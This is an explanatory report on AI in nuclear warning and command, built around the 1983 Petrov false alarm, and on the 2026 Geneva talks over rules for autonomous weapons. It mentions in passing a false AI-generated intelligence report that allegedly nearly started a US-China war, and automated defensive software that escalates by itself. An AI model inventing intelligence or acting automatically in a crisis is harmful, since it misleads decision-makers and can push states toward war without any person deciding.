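None of these experiments measured how much a model's advice changes a commander's decisions. Researchers could test this by presenting two groups of officers with the same crisis, giving only one group a model's list of options, and comparing the groups' decisions.

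## The 1983 false alarm and AI in nuclear decisions

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow when a computer reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile. It then reported four more. Petrov had to decide whether to believe the reports, and he judged correctly that the alarm was false.

### What Petrov knew

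The warning came from Oko, a set of satellites that watched American missile fields for the heat of rocket exhaust. Soviet ground radars could detect warheads only after they rose above the horizon, which gave leaders up to 15 minutes to respond. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) explains that the satellites were supposed to extend this to perhaps 30 minutes.

Relations with the United States were very bad. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people, and Soviet leaders worried that a NATO exercise planned for that autumn was a cover for an invasion.

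Petrov expected an American attack to be massive and thought nobody would start a war with five missiles. He also had reason to distrust the satellites. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), he was a software engineer who spent most of his time fine-tuning Oko's programs, and the system had entered service in late 1982 before it was fully ready. Physics Today's *nuclear false alarm* reports that the ground radars showed nothing unusual. This was weak evidence at first, because radar could not have detected the warheads in the early minutes of a real attack.

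Forden and colleagues think that sunlight caused the alarm. The satellites viewed the missile fields at a very shallow angle so that the atmosphere would absorb stray light. But near the autumn equinox, the sun, the satellite and a missile base in Montana lined up, and high clouds probably reflected the light like mirrors. As more clouds reflected sunlight, the computer counted more launches. Oko used no machine learning, but it was brittle, like Patriot's fixed rules.

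### How close it came to war

Pavel Podvig, who co-wrote that reconstruction, doubts the popular account that Petrov prevented a nuclear war. The alarm had to pass through at least three more levels of command before anyone could act on it, and he is certain that one of them would have recognised it as false. He also argues that the Soviet Union had built its forces to absorb a nuclear attack and then retaliate. On this view, its leaders might have ordered preparations but would not have launched anything until nuclear weapons exploded on Soviet soil.

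Bruce Blair, an American specialist in nuclear command, called the incident the closest his country had come to accidental nuclear war. He thought that if officers had told Soviet leaders an attack was under way, the leaders would have had only a couple of minutes to decide and would have retaliated.

Podvig has better evidence about how the Soviet system worked, but frightened leaders might not have followed its plans. Even without an immediate launch, a confirmed alarm could have been dangerous, because American intelligence might have noticed Soviet forces preparing and misread the reason. Podvig still praises Petrov, who did not know what his superiors would do with the warning.

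### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose the chance of an attack in a given period is 1 in 10,000, and a sensor detects 99.9 per cent of attacks but raises a false alarm in 1 of every 1,000 quiet periods. Over 10 million periods there would be 1,000 attacks, and the sensor would detect 999 of them. It would also raise 9,999 false alarms in the 9,999,000 quiet periods. Only 999 of the 10,998 alarms, or about 9 per cent, would be real.

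The same calculation can include Petrov's reasoning about the five missiles. If only one real attack in 100 began with so few missiles, but every false alarm showed that few, the chance of a real attack would fall from 9 per cent to about 0.1 per cent.

A second sensor with the same error rates would help even more. If both raised an alarm, the chance of an attack would be about 99 per cent. If only the first did, the chance would return to about 1 in 10,000. These figures hold only if the sensors fail independently, which is not the case for two satellites viewing the same clouds from the same angle.

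The chance that an alarm is real also depends on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. If leaders think the chance of an attack is 1 in 100, a single alarm from the original sensor raises it to 91 per cent. A frightened government therefore has more reason to believe the same alarm, although its fear may be mistaken.

AI could improve the sensor. If it cut false alarms to 1 in 100,000 quiet periods, an alarm would be right about 91 per cent of the time, even with the original 1 in 10,000 chance of attack. By the 3/*n* rule used for the Navy's boats, engineers would need about 300,000 quiet periods without a false alarm to show that a system was this good. If each period lasted a day, that would take more than 800 years. They can instead test the system on old recordings of clouds, sunlight and space launches, but they have no recordings of a real nuclear attack. All these probabilities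 are invented, and nobody knows the true chance of an attack.

### Where AI could enter nuclear decisions

Militaries have used computers for nuclear warning since the Cold War, so the question is which tasks machine-learning software will take over. A commander could refuse to let AI launch weapons but still depend on it for all information about an attack.

| Task | Possible use of AI | What could go wrong |
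|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Telling missiles from clouds, debris and space launches | A false alarm, or a missed attack |
| Intelligence | Combining reports to judge a rival's intentions | An invented or misread sign of preparation |
| Planning | Drafting options and matching weapons to targets | A list that leaves out the cautious choices |
| Communications | Rerouting messages and blocking intruders | A lost order, or an automatic counterattack |
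| Launch authority | Ordering a launch without a person | A nuclear strike that nobody decided on |

War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) warns that language models could distort intelligence by inventing facts. It also claims that a false AI-generated report nearly "started a war" between the United States and China during the American operation against Iran, but it gives this only one sentence, which is too little to show how close the two countries came. Invented facts like these are hard to correct because an analyst may have no independent evidence of what a rival's leaders intend, whereas radar can be used to check a satellite warning.

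The known system closest to automatic launch was Perimeter, often called Dead Hand. The Soviet Union introduced it in the mid-1980s to ensure retaliation if an attack killed the country's leaders. It relied partly on sensors designed to detect signs of nuclear explosions. According to most detailed accounts, a crew in a protected bunker still had to send the launch order.

### What governments have promised

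In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep people in control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House statement quoted in BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024). It was the first such statement by the two countries, but it is narrower than the 2022 pledge because it covers only the decision itself. It would allow a president to make that decision in three minutes with only a single AI assessment to go on.

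The defence act that Congress passed in December 2024 made it US policy that AI should not weaken the principle that people must act to carry out a president's order to use nuclear weapons. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly introduced two broader bills on human responsibility and skills in military AI. Neither had passed by late November, according to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026).

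The United States and China discussed the subject again in 2026. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that Donald Trump and Xi agreed in May to start a government dialogue on AI. In September they set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after the Trump administration's term for AI, and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the two sides also expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

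Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Xi had said publicly at the meeting that AI must always remain under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks.

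Bessent's version covers far more than nuclear weapons, but "involved" is a weaker word than "control", since even the Israeli officer who spent 20 seconds on each name was involved. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments have yet to settle which operations count as major and how much a person must do. In September, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University had already urged both countries to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control", so that they could not use the same words for different levels of autonomy (The Straits Times, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*).

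Vladimir Putin joined Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen to declare that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they also promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date. Croucher (2026) notes in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* that Russia had endorsed the same sentence in January 2022, 52 days before it invaded Ukraine and began hinting at nuclear use. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces expired in February 2026.

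### Less time to decide

A missile fired from the United States takes about half an hour to reach Russia. Suppose warning staff need four minutes to detect and assess the launch, aides need three to brief the leader, and crews need five to receive an order and fire. The leader then has 18 minutes to decide. If a submarine fires from closer and its missile arrives in 15 minutes, the leader has three minutes to decide.

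AI could reduce this time even if missiles flew no faster. If one country uses AI to plan and coordinate attacks more quickly, its rival might fear losing its weapons before its leaders can respond, and so prepare orders in advance or plan to fire on warning alone. The rival's leaders would then have less chance to question a false alarm, and anyone in Petrov's position would have less time to look for a second source.

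Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army wants to use AI to act faster than its adversaries. He fears that commanders under pressure will come to rely on a machine's recommendations. The 1983 false alarm lends his concern some support, because it was a serious one and came from Oko, which the Soviet Union had rushed into service to gain 15 minutes. It is still conjecture that AI will shorten nuclear decisions, since governments could also use faster analysis to give their leaders more time to decide.

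### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Nuclear deterrence depends on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack. Submarines are hard to find, and truck-mounted missiles can move before an enemy hits them. Machine learning might detect faint signs of both by combining satellite images, sonar, radio signals and records of past movements.

Better tracking could cause instability even if nobody wanted a war. If one country believes it can find nearly all its rival's weapons, a first strike looks more feasible. The rival fears losing its ability to retaliate, so it builds more missiles, keeps them ready to fire or lets junior commanders launch them. In a crisis, the rival may feel it must use its weapons before losing them, and the first country may strike to prevent that.

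A successful first strike would require extraordinary accuracy. If a country had ten submarines at sea and its enemy had a 95 per cent chance of finding and sinking each one, the chance of destroying all ten would be only 60 per cent. A single surviving submarine could still destroy many cities. A country such as Britain, which normally keeps one armed submarine on patrol, has a much smaller margin of safety. But a country's fear of such a strike matters as well as the true odds, and its planners cannot know how good the enemy's secret software is.

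A partial precedent dates from 1961, when American satellite pictures showed that the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than many Americans had feared. That was reassuring, but White House staff also used the new intelligence to study a small surprise attack that might destroy most of the Soviet nuclear force. President Kennedy did not order the attack. Calculations like the one about submarines show how such a strike might work, but there is no public evidence that AI lets any country track another's entire submarine force.

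### Automated forces that react to each other

Suppose a Chinese program probes an American military network by mistake. An American defensive program blocks the probe and disables the computer that sent it, which also carries messages for China's nuclear forces. Chinese software reports an attack on nuclear command and responds. BOL News' *US-China military AI race raises alarm over nuclear escalation* describes a similar chain of events, in which one country retaliates before officials can establish what happened.

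Whether such an exchange escalates depends on how strongly each side responds. If each response is 20 per cent stronger than the last, the tenth is about six times as strong as the original action, but if each is 20 per cent weaker, the tenth is about 10 per cent as strong. If people review each response for an hour, ten responses take ten hours, and officials may notice the pattern and stop it. If software responds every second, officials have ten seconds to do the same.

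Automatic systems can worsen one another's reactions, as happened in financial markets on 6 May 2010. American share prices fell sharply within minutes, partly because of automated trading, and soon recovered most of their losses. A five-second automatic pause in one futures market helped to stop the fall. In a war between two countries, no outside operator could pause both sides, although each country could programme its own systems to pause.

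*U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI* (Konaev, Chahal and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar danger from autonomous boats that deceive an enemy in the South China Sea. How this could lead to nuclear war is conjecture, and Liao says experts still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or escalate one. The language-model games modelled deliberate choices, so they provide no evidence about this kind of accident.

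The planned incident channel is meant for such cases. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, another American think tank, says that news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both countries' leaders. But Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need its own companies to report such incidents to it. In the ten-second exchange, a telephone call could help only after the damage had begun.

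### Why each side fears falling behind

Trump expressed one view of the competition when he said that "whoever wins SI wins". China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. Each government can see that rushing to deploy AI is dangerous and still believe that waiting is worse.

A simple model shows how this happens. Suppose a government values the outcome at 3 if both sides hold back, 2 if only it deploys a risky system, 1 if both do, and 0 if only its rival does. It should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. If falling behind would be a disaster, worth −10 instead of 0, the government needs to be about 92 per cent sure that its rival will hold back. If deploying alone is worth 4, more than mutual restraint, the government will deploy whatever it expects its rival to do.

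Inspections could help a government that mainly fears being left behind by giving it more confidence in its rival's restraint, but they would not persuade one that wants to win. Checking is also difficult, since satellites can count missile silos but cannot show how much a warning system relies on a neural network. War on the Rocks therefore expects more from voluntary measures such as hotlines than from an AI arms treaty. These measures can reduce misunderstandings, but the September agreements have no means of verification and leave both countries free to keep racing.

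The scores in the model are invented, but the fears they represent are real and can shape policy. Konaev and colleagues warned in 2020 that adopting AI too eagerly could leave troops using systems without understanding how those systems fail. In nuclear forces, that could mean relying on warning software before anyone knows how it behaves in unusual conditions.

### How better warning could calm a crisis

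AI could also make nuclear war less likely. In 1984 the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite to view the American missile fields from a different angle, so that sunlight could not blind both satellites at once. By 2000 Russia had more than 15 years of data on natural events that could confuse its sensors. Software trained on such data might recognise reflected sunlight within seconds and leave leaders more time to think.

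The satellite pictures of 1961 are evidence that good intelligence can remove an exaggerated fear. AI might also ease fears by showing that a rival's missile trucks have not left their bases, or by finding an innocent explanation for unusual radio traffic. These benefits remain conjecture, since no public record shows that AI has calmed a nuclear crisis. The RAND Europe study by Black and colleagues lists "deep uncertainty around AI impacts" among its most important findings.

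Better warning can help a government calm a crisis only if the government can safely wait before responding. If its submarines and mobile launchers can survive an attack, its leaders can respond to an alarm by checking other sensors and calling the rival. If they expect to lose those weapons within minutes, even an accurate estimate that the alarm is probably false may not reassure them. Software that protects a country's own forces from surprise attack could therefore improve stability more than software that locates a rival's forces.

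## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

Governments began discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva in 2014, and for the past few years they have worked on written rules. In September 2026 they agreed on elements that the rules could contain, but in November they failed to agree on whether the rules should be legally binding.

### How one country can stop the talks

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) has 128 member states and protocols on particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. States agreed to ban blinding lasers in 1995, before armies used them widely, so the convention has produced a preventive ban at least once.

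Members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. Each protocol binds only the states that accept it, so the United States or Russia could stay out of a protocol on autonomous weapons that others adopted. The consensus rule also lets either of them block its adoption. Defenders of the rule argue that a text every military power has accepted is worth more than a stricter one that the states with the weapons ignore.

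States can also use the rule to obstruct procedure. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* reports that the 2025 annual meeting lasted 31 minutes, after its Ugandan president took the post on the understanding that he would run a shortened meeting. On 31 August 2026 Russia accepted the rules for the expert group's final session on condition that non-governmental organisations made no accusations against states, according to an unofficial automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

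The convention's members first put the subject on their agenda in 2013, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2023 they asked the expert group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" by 2026, without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised a draft after each round of talks. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of this draft. By August 2026 the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70, and Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) put the number at 76 after the September session. Seventy of those states were members of the convention, which is a majority of its membership but far short of consensus.

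### What the experts adopted in September

The group officially stopped the clock on Friday 4 September and adopted its report early on Saturday. All 128 members agreed to it, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Comparing the report with the December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), shows what changed (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapons systems).

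The definition in the December draft covered weapons that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks. Hours before the group adopted the final version, the chair said that its definition also depended on what a system could do, according to a United Nations transcript. The group had rejected proposals to base the definition on a weapon's purpose or primary function instead. A manufacturer therefore could not avoid the rules by selling a self-targeting drone as a remotely piloted one with an extra mode.

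By September the definition also excluded cases in which the people behind an attack determine the "specific target or specific group of targets". The chair explained that a specific group meant something like a particular formation those people had identified. The system is still covered if they choose only a class, such as tanks, and the software picks among the tanks it finds. Without this reading, an army could claim that "all tanks in this province" was a group of targets chosen by a person. But this is the chair's interpretation, and a government could dispute it later.

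The United States wanted the definition to mention "lethal force". France objected that the law of war does not define lethality, and argued that the definition should also cover weapons that injure people or destroy objects.

**Human control.** Under the December draft, complying with international law required "context-appropriate human judgement and control". States were to limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and to ensure that they could deactivate a weapon or that it would disable itself. The final text still requires human control and judgement, but Human Rights Watch reports that it refers only to the law of war and no longer mentions ethical considerations. The narrower legal reference matters less, because the CCW applies only in armed conflict. An opinion article republished by Formosa Deportiva complains that the report ignores the use of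 such weapons against protesters, but this forum was never well suited to that problem. Dropping the ethical reference is more serious, because the dignity objection to autonomous weapons applies even to lawful attacks.

**Prohibited systems.** The December draft prohibited the use of autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of war or whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as that law requires. This largely restated existing law. The draft went further by barring states from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully, apart from a few for training and countermeasures. The chair deleted this paragraph on 3 September, so the elements alone would no longer stop a state from building and exporting such weapons. He explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken obligations that states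 already had, according to the United Nations transcript of that day. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion.

Human Rights Watch also reports that references to design and development, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, were removed. The chair had added the last four terms in 2026, after the December draft. They were still in dispute two days before the session ended, according to the United Nations transcript. Australia and Singapore wanted to soften them with a word such as "adequately". Ukraine, which has more reason than most to want freedom in using new weapons, called the requirement for predictability and reliability "ordinary common sense". The British delegate said traceability means being able to reconstruct the data and logic behind a system's outputs, which investigators of a strike may need to do.

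**Accountability.** The December draft stated that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026) welcomed this principle. The draft also required states to suppress violations and to have effective ways of investigating incidents. On 3 September the chair softened these two duties to reflect differing national obligations and to avoid interfering in countries' internal affairs. Ukraine had argued the day before that the duties were not purely internal matters. The elements therefore add little to the existing law on responsibility, which has so far produced no public accountability for the Minab strike.

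### Who weakened the text

Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. Austria told a meeting on 8 September that "a few delegations" had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute, but did not name them.

The transcripts show that other countries also wanted weaker wording. Türkiye objected to the growing use of "must", to references to international law beyond the law of war, and to a clause based on Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which it has not joined. It also said for the record that human control need not be constant or direct. Britain supported several American suggestions and proposed dropping the word "traceable". Some of the hardest bargaining took place in informal meetings, so the public record does not show who demanded each deletion.

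The article republished by Formosa Deportiva accuses American and Russian lawyers of weakening a provision on human review of targets developed by AI. It does not identify the provision or give evidence. The accusation may refer to a clause in the December draft that called for a human to assess the legal obligations involved in using an autonomous weapon, but that clause did not cover software that only proposes targets.

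### Three positions

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons with unpredictable effects and those that target people. In a working paper for the September session, the ICRC (2026) proposed limiting the targets of other autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as warships and tanks, but not a bridge that becomes a target only because an army uses it. Stop Killer Robots has a similar position and would ban any autonomous weapon that people cannot meaningfully control.

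A practical reason to treat people differently from objects is that fighters can surrender or be wounded, and software struggles to tell them from civilians. The distinction between people and objects is imperfect, since the ban would still let a machine attack a tank and kill its crew.

Russia sees no "convincing arguments" for new restrictions or prohibitions, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the preparatory meeting on 8 September. Russia's delegate said that existing law applied fully, that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war, and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. He wanted the expert group to remain "a forum for discussions".

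The United States also considers existing law sufficient, but has been more willing to spell out what that law requires. In 2023 it and six allies proposed draft articles listing the prohibitions and precautions that they believed already followed from the law of war. On 31 August its delegate said an agreed definition would be "a tremendous advance". The United States objects mainly to binding rules and to wording that goes beyond current law, whereas Russia questions the need for any new restriction.

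Brazil spoke for 39 member states, including Austria, France, Germany and Pakistan, that favour a two-tier approach. Under this approach, a treaty would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the design and use of others. The African Group also supports negotiations, but warned that the rules should not hinder lawful technology that states need for defence. All these governments would accept weaker bans than the ICRC proposes, at least as a basis for talks.

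The value of these weapons in combat makes agreement harder. Türkiye warned that one draft measure could hamper systems that have to complete their mission when communications fail. The armies in Ukraine want these weapons mainly because they can do this. A drone would lose much of its advantage if it had to keep a radio link so that someone could always recall it. The December draft avoided this problem by allowing a self-destruct or self-deactivation mechanism instead.

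Verification is another obstacle. The December draft only encouraged states to exchange information about their legal reviews. Britain said such exchanges could build confidence, but Türkiye insisted that nobody should have to share source code or training data. Last-mile and self-targeting drones can use the same hardware, so counting drones would not reveal a breach. Inspectors would need to examine the software and confirm that troops used the same version. The blinding-laser protocol has no inspection system either, but a laser designed to blind is easier to recognise than prohibited software.

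### Two systems under the September text

The table shows how the December draft, with the changes made public in September, applies to a drone that selects its own target and to a program that proposes targets to an officer.

| Rule | Self-targeting drone | Target-proposing program |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Covered if people choose only a class of target | Not covered |
| Ban on weapons with effects that people cannot anticipate and limit | Applies | Does not apply |
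| Limits on target types, area and duration | Recommended | Do not apply |
| Measures against automation bias | Recommended | Do not apply |
| Legal review | Applies, within each state's existing obligations | Only if a state counts the software as a means of warfare |
| Distinction, proportionality and precautions | Apply | Apply to the attacks that people order |

If the Ukrainian account of the Zaporizhzhia strike is right, that drone falls within the definition because its software selected a target from a class of objects. But if a planner had marked a specific propane tank in advance, the exclusion would apply, even though the drone, the warhead and the deaths would have been the same. Investigators would have to establish how the attackers had programmed a drone before they could tell which rules covered it.

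The ICRC's proposal would be easier to apply here. Civilian propane tanks are not military objectives by nature, so software that searches for them would break the rule before anyone launched the drone. Investigators could see the breach in the recovered code without judging whether a commander had exercised enough control.

Lavender and the Maven Smart System fall outside the definition as long as a person orders each attack. France explained on 31 August that the definition excludes systems in which a human does the targeting. The measures against automation bias therefore apply only to autonomous weapons, although the bias is at least as serious when an officer approves a list of targets that software has drawn up.

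Without this limit, a treaty might never be finished, because it would have to regulate all decision support, including maps, databases and search tools. But the limit leaves a large gap. Suppose that software lists 200 buildings, an officer approves them all in ten minutes, and drones then attack each one. The chair said that the exclusion applies to targets that people "have themselves determined". A strict lawyer could argue that three seconds per building is too short to determine a target, but the army could cite the officer's signature as evidence of a decision. The elements set no minimum time or standard of evidence for that decision, so an army could use a hasty approval to keep its drones outside the rules.

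### The November compromise

In October the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, with 163 states in favour. This was a strong result for supporters of a treaty before the Review Conference, a major meeting of the convention's members held on 16–20 November. However, the resolution does not oblige any state to negotiate, and a similar majority of 166 states had voted in December 2024 for a weaker resolution on holding consultations.

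Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference open formal negotiations on a binding treaty. Khaama Press, citing Reuters, reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 supporters.

The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November with a compromise. Anews reports that the expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument on how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons, together with other possible measures. The group is to recommend the instrument's legal form in 2028.

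This is some progress, because the group's task has changed from listing the elements of an instrument to writing one. Anews reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a treaty finished by the end of 2026, but the group will not recommend a legal form until two years after that. Decisions will still require consensus, so the governments that blocked a treaty in 2026 can do so again. Procedural disputes also prevented the conference from reviewing how states were carrying out the existing protocols. Campaigners complained that states had shut them out of many of the discussions.

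### Summits and declarations

Other agreements on military AI cover more kinds of software but are not binding. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on responsible military AI, known as REAIM, in The Hague in 2023. A second summit in Seoul in 2024 produced a "Blueprint for Action", which about 60 countries supported but China did not. At the third, in A Coruña in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final document, and the United States and China both declined.

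In 2023 the United States also launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 50 countries have endorsed. It calls for legal reviews, testing, trained personnel and ways to shut down a system that behaves unexpectedly. Unlike the Geneva elements, it applies to decision support as well as weapons, so its principles would cover Maven. But no outside body checks whether governments follow them, and neither Russia nor China has joined. The General Assembly has taken up nuclear weapons separately, and a 2025 United Nations committee report includes a draft resolution on the possible risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications.

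These declarations can help armed forces that already want to use AI carefully by giving them common standards for training and testing. They do much less to restrain a government that does not want to follow those standards.

### A treaty without the major powers

States that want binding rules could negotiate them elsewhere. Stop Killer Robots has suggested the General Assembly, where a majority could start negotiations without the consent of the United States or Russia. A group of willing governments could also hold its own conference. Campaigners and governments did this to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997, after talks under the CCW had produced only restrictions, and to ban cluster munitions in 2008.

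The main advantage of negotiating a treaty outside the Geneva talks is that no state could veto strong rules. The treaty could ban weapons that target people, and if France, Germany or Italy joined, it would bind countries with large arms industries. It could also discourage banks and suppliers from supporting the banned weapons, and make the weapons harder for other governments to justify. The treaty banning anti-personnel mines has about 160 members, and the legal trade in those mines has almost disappeared.

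The United States, Russia and China never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, and Russia has laid mines across large parts of Ukraine. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, decided to leave the treaty because they feared an attack. Members might abandon a treaty on autonomous weapons for the same reason if they believed that Russian drones could choose targets when jammed and their own could not. Such a treaty would also be harder to enforce than the mine ban, because inspectors can watch soldiers destroy a stockpile of mines but cannot be sure that an army has deleted every copy of a program.

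Leaving the CCW could also reduce the pressure on the major powers. Russia calls discussion in other forums "counterproductive" and might use a separate treaty as a reason to stop cooperating in Geneva. Britain considers the CCW "uniquely suited" to the work. Some governments that supported a treaty in November might not join one negotiated elsewhere, since Brazil's group had called for negotiations "within the CCW".

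Waiting makes sense only if the United States and Russia are likely to accept binding rules in 2028, and neither has given much sign that it will. Supporters of binding rules could stay in the Geneva talks while preparing a separate treaty that bans only autonomous weapons that target people. States that joined would commit themselves before their armed forces came to depend on such weapons, though the treaty would not stop Russia from using them in Ukraine.
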